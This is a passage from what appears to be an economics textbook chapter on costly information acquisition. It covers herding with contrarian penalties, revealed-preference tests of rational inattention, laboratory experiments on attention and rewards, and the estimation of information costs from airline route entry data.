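When people act in turn, they can learn from earlier choices instead of paying for information of their own. Suppose people in a line each choose between two options, which are equally likely to be correct. A correct choice earns 1, and each person can pay 0.05 for a test that is right two thirds of the time. The first person buys the test and follows it. The second sees that choice and knows it has a 2/3 chance of being right. Like the doctor's second run of test A, a test of her own would not make her better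 off, so she copies the first person without testing. Everyone after her does the same, so there is a 1/3 chance that the whole line chooses wrong.

*Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2026) adds a penalty of k times the share of earlier people who chose the same option. An analyst, for instance, may gain less from a recommendation that everyone else has already made. With k = 0.2, the second person loses 0.2 by agreeing with the first. If she tests and the result contradicts the first person's choice, both options are equally likely to be right, so she chooses the other one and avoids the penalty. The result contradicts that choice 4/9 of the time, so the test is worth 0.089 to her and she buys it.

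| Strength of the penalty, k | Chance that beliefs end up favouring the wrong option | Average number of tests bought |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.11 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.11 to 0.46 | 1/5 | 3.6 |
| 0.46 to 0.735 | 1/9 | 7 |
| Above 0.735 | 1/17 | 10.6 |

Once k is above about 0.88, a stronger penalty no longer improves beliefs, but it does make choices worse, because some people knowingly pick the option that is probably wrong. At k = 2, only about 69% of choices are correct in the long run.

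Learning always stops in this example because of the fixed fee. Ivanik and Lukyanov prove that with a fee of F, the average number of tests can't exceed the prior variance divided by F², however strong the penalty. That limit is 100 tests here.

Without a fixed fee, learning can go on forever if very weak information is worth buying. Suppose each person can choose the precision of a normally distributed signal. To someone who is indifferent between her options, the value of a weak signal is proportional to the square root of its precision, so a signal with a hundredth of the precision is worth a tenth as much. If the cost is proportional to precision, a weak enough signal is always worth its cost to her.

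As people become nearly certain, they remain indifferent between the options only if the penalty for popularity, k, is strong enough. If k is below 1, someone who is nearly certain would change her choice only after an extremely unlikely signal. Weak signals are then not worth even their tiny cost, and strong ones cost too much, so people stop learning after a finite number of purchases and their beliefs never reach certainty. If k is at least 1, the popularity of the leading option can make people indifferent at any belief, and beliefs converge to the truth.

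That last result depends on how quickly popularity changes. Suppose k is 1 and the most recent choice counts for 80% of an option's popularity. The first person buys a weak signal, which moves beliefs only from 50% to about 52%, but her choice raises the popularity of the option she picks to 90%. The second person picks the other option without learning anything, and the choices alternate forever, so half of them are wrong. If popularity gave equal weight to all past choices, people would eventually learn the truth and nearly all would choose correctly.

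## Do people and data fit these models?

Every model so far assumes that people weigh the value of information against its cost. An outsider can't see the cost of paying attention or what a person has learned. But an experimenter who gives a person the same problem many times, and knows the true state each time, can estimate how often that person takes each action in each state.

### What choices reveal about a hidden cost

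Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, work out when data of this kind are consistent with at least one cost function, whatever its form. Two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

1. Whenever she takes an action, it must be the best one given how likely each state is when she takes it. This is the obedience condition for a single person.
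2. Swapping her experiments among the problems she faced must not raise her total expected payoff before costs.

Suppose a person earns a prize only if she correctly names which of two equally likely states has occurred. In one problem the prize is 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and she is right two thirds of the time in each state. In another problem the prize is 10 in both states, and she is right three quarters of the time. The table shows her expected earnings in each problem at each level of accuracy.

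| | Right 2/3 of the time | Right 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes of 10 and 20 | 10.00 (observed) | 11.25 |
| Prizes of 10 and 10 | 6.67 | 7.50 (observed) |

She earns 17.5 in total. If she had swapped the two experiments, she would have earned 17.92 at the same total cost, so no cost function can explain her choices. They do satisfy the first condition, but only barely. If she were right 60% of the time in the first problem, they would fail that condition too, because naming the first state would earn her 6 on average and naming the second would earn 8.

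Caplin and Dean prove that if any cost function explains a person's choices, a monotone one does too, so assuming monotonicity doesn't restrict the data any further. We can see why by replacing the original cost function with the monotone envelope described earlier, which assigns each experiment the lowest cost of any experiment at least as informative. If this lowers an experiment's cost, she could already have had a more informative one at that cost, and it would be worth at least as much to her. She therefore has no reason to change her choices.

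Strict monotonicity does restrict the data. Suppose action A yields a payoff of 1 in both states, and action B yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Someone who takes B in the first state and A in the second satisfies both conditions, and free information would explain her behaviour. But if learning the state costs anything, she should always take A without learning it. Her behaviour violates separation, because A is a best response to both of her beliefs.

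### How accuracy responds to rewards

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran four experiments with students in New York. A screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the best choice depended on how many were red. There was no fee or time limit, so a subject who counted carefully would always choose correctly.

In the first experiment, 28 subjects saw either 49 or 51 red balls. They could take a safe 50 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $20, or a second option that paid a little more than 50 points with 51 red balls and less with 49. When there were 51, they chose the second option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which gave subjects a strong reason to find out the number. Subjects now chose the second option 56% of the time when there were 51. If their information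 were fixed, adding an option could not have made an existing one more popular.

The second experiment varied the reward for naming the right state from 5 to 95 points towards a $40 prize. The average accuracy of its 52 subjects rose from 67% to 75%, and 81% of them showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. The test is easy to pass, since here the second condition requires only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. But the rise in accuracy is evidence against a fixed capacity for attention, under which accuracy wouldn't respond to rewards.

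These choices also put bounds on the cost. Each gain in accuracy must have cost at least what it would have earned at the lower reward, and at most what it earned at the higher one. Average accuracy was about 71% for 40 points and 72.5% for 70 points. Summed over the steps, the bounds imply that going from 67% to 75% cost the average subject between about 2.5 and 5 points. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, compare this kind of calculation to inferring a firm's costs from its supply curve.

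Specific cost formulas fit the data much worse than the general theory does. Under the entropy cost, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points would make fewer than one mistake in 100,000 for 95 points. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost with equal weights, she would make about one in 50. Subjects were wrong a quarter of the time for 95 points. That average is a little misleading, because some subjects were nearly always right and others were close to guessing at any reward. But accuracy also tended to rise too slowly within individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons of the same person at two rewards, and accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts in 66 of them and significantly faster in 8.

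Another experiment varied the prior. Under a posterior-separable cost, a subject should reach the same two posteriors whenever the prior lies between them, and should learn nothing when it lies outside them. The 54 subjects partly fit this prediction. Among those who should have kept learning, the posteriors differed significantly in only one of six comparisons at the 10% level. But only about three in ten of those who should have stopped learning always chose the action that the prior favoured.

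In the last experiment, a version of the earlier dots task, 23 subjects had to say whether more than 50 balls were red. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball by which the red count differed from 50, contrary to what the entropy cost predicts. The cost functions that fit all the data best make nearby states harder to tell apart than distant ones, and let accuracy respond to rewards more flexibly than the entropy cost does. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), reaches the same conclusion.

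The finding about distance matters for coordination games, where the entropy cost allows many equilibria but a cost that depends strongly enough on the distance between states leaves only one. The finding is evidence for some dependence on distance, but it can't show whether the dependence is strong enough to leave one equilibrium. That depends on how the cost changes as two states become arbitrarily close, and the number of balls can't change by less than one.

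### Who says yes when information is costly

Higher payments for taking part in something risky, such as a medical trial, may attract more people who find it hard to learn about the risk than people who find it easy. Suppose a gamble loses 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the payment for taking it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the entropy cost, where a higher λ means learning is harder, someone with λ = 0.1 goes from taking the gamble 50% of the time to 51%, because she mostly finds out whether it will lose and acts on that. Someone with λ = 0.3 goes from 50% to 60%.

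Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2018), in *Attention and Selection Effects*, tested this with 584 students in Cologne, who were offered €2, €6 or €10 to take a gamble that lost either €0 or €12. Before deciding, they could look through a list of solved addition problems. Most of the solutions were correct if the gamble lost nothing and wrong if it lost €12. Longer lists took more work to check. Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased participation from 40% to just under 55% with 25 problems, and from 15% to over 60% with 100.

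The payment also changed who took part. Ambuehl and colleagues asked subjects how much they would need to be paid to check more sums, and ranked them by their answers. Each extra €4 for the gamble raised the average rank of those who accepted it by 2.3 percentage points. The effect is small but in the predicted direction, and participants' average score on a reasoning test also fell. In a control treatment, the computer told everyone how many of 20 sums were correct and hid the rest. Higher payments in that treatment did not draw in more of the people who dislike checking sums. When Ambuehl and colleagues controlled for this treatment and for risk aversion together, the estimate barely changed but was no longer statistically significant.

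### Paying for information that can't help

Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, show that people can buy more information, rather than less, when they know that free information is on its way. In their experiment, 156 students in Guatemala and California guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Of the 100 balls in the jar, 60 had the jar's colour. Each student got four free draws and could buy up to five more.

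Suppose a student has seen all four free draws, and three were red. One or two more draws can't overturn her guess, so she should buy at least three or none. Now suppose she has seen two draws, both red, and knows that two more are coming. Her belief is the same, a 9/13 chance that the jar is red, but one purchased draw might decide her final guess.

Aycinena and colleagues found that 34.5% of students bought something in the first situation, and 53.5% of a different group did in the second. When the same students faced both, the figures were 31% and 41%. When the draws seen so far were tied, so that even one more would be useful, the promise of free draws made students buy less often, as the theory predicts. When the promise encouraged buying, it didn't make their guesses more accurate.

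Students also bought more than they should have, and risk aversion can't explain it. In the comparison between students, more than a quarter of purchases were for an even number of draws, even though the last draw could never give the buyer a strict reason to change her guess. This counts against the separation condition, which assumes that nobody pays for information she has no use for. The share of such purchases fell with practice, to 22% in the second half.

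### Experiments with several players

A direct test of separation in a game needs exact ties, like the one created by the market that pays 0 in the two investors' game. Denti and Ravid conclude that only a tightly controlled setting could test separation. An experimenter can make the payoffs exactly equal, but would also have to keep subjects from buying signals out of curiosity.

Some experiments test something more basic, whether players pay more attention when an opponent gives them reason to. In a 2024 experiment by Almog and Martin, a seller who knows a product's value makes an offer to a buyer who has to work it out. When Almog and Martin gave sellers a better alternative to selling, sellers asked for the high price more often, and buyers made fewer mistakes. So buyers' attention responded to what sellers were likely to do, though the entropy cost doesn't fully explain how. In a game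 studied by de Clippel and Rozen, one player chooses how much to obscure the state, and the other then chooses what to learn about it. The second player essentially faces a single-person decision problem, so Caplin and Dean's approach applies to her.

It is harder to predict what an opponent will choose to know. Spurlino finds that subjects almost entirely ignored their opponents' learning and treated the game as a problem for one person. They responded to correct beliefs about their opponents' behaviour when he supplied them, so the difficulty was in working those beliefs out. Many of the results on trade and commitment assume that players can do this. Players might instead form accurate beliefs from experience, since a seller can learn how often buyers accept each price without thinking about what the buyers know.

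Experiments have tested the results on commitment most directly. Huck and Müller's leaders, as described earlier, kept most of their advantage when followers saw their moves with a little noise. In a 2004 experiment, Morgan and Várdy made followers pay to look. Leaders largely kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. But even when looking was cheap, subjects didn't play an equilibrium. Followers looked less often as the price rose, but in the mixed equilibria the price doesn't affect how often they look.

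None of these experiments tests the prediction that a buyer does worse with nearly free information than with free information, or that a small monitoring cost removes the quiche equilibria in the beer-and-quiche game. They also don't test whether players who buy information can end up spending as much on it as it is worth to them.

### Estimating costs from field data

Outside the laboratory, economists have applied these models to choices of insurance, laundry detergent and presidential candidates. Field data usually show what people chose but not what they could have known, so economists have to assume more. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* studies which of 7,882 US routes airlines served in 2010. It treats the low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as another. Each player is unsure of part of the profit from serving a route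 and can learn about it, at an entropy cost, before deciding whether to serve the route.

The estimation works as follows:

1. In the model, a player's chance of serving a route rises with its expected profit, so the economist can work back from how often it serves similar routes to the profit it expected.
2. To measure the effect of competition, the economist needs something that changes one player's profit and not the other's. The framework uses the share of routes from the two airports that a player's airlines already serve. A high share makes that player more likely to enter, so the other player's response shows how much it minds competition.
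3. Multiplying all profits and the price of information by the same number changes nobody's behaviour. The framework therefore sets the price of information to 1.

Because of the third step, the data identify only how large profits are relative to the cost of information, not the cost itself. The estimates suggest that low-cost carriers reduce the other airlines' profits from a route, but that the other airlines have no significant effect on theirs. They also imply that low-cost carriers learn less, an average of 0.036 nats per route compared with 0.054 for the others. The paper attributes this to their business model, which keeps costs down.

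That reading is stronger than the estimates can support. The framework also assumes that the unknown part of profit has a standard deviation of 1 for both players. When that standard deviation and the price of information are fixed, a player's chance of entering a route determines how much it learns there. It learns most when it is equally likely to enter or stay out, and almost nothing when either choice is nearly certain. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects how predictable their entry is, and isn't evidence that information costs one group more than the other.

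The framework fits the data better than a model in which each player knows its own profit shock for free, with a log likelihood of −5,839 against −5,987. In both models, the chance of entry depends on expected profit, and the models differ only in the shape of that curve. Under the entropy cost, the chance is 0 when expected profit is below −0.5 and 1 when it is above 0.5, because beyond those points learning isn't worth its cost. With free information, the curve is flatter and never reaches 0 or 1. The better fit favours the steeper curve, but another cost of information would produce a different curve, and the laboratory evidence counts against the entropy cost.
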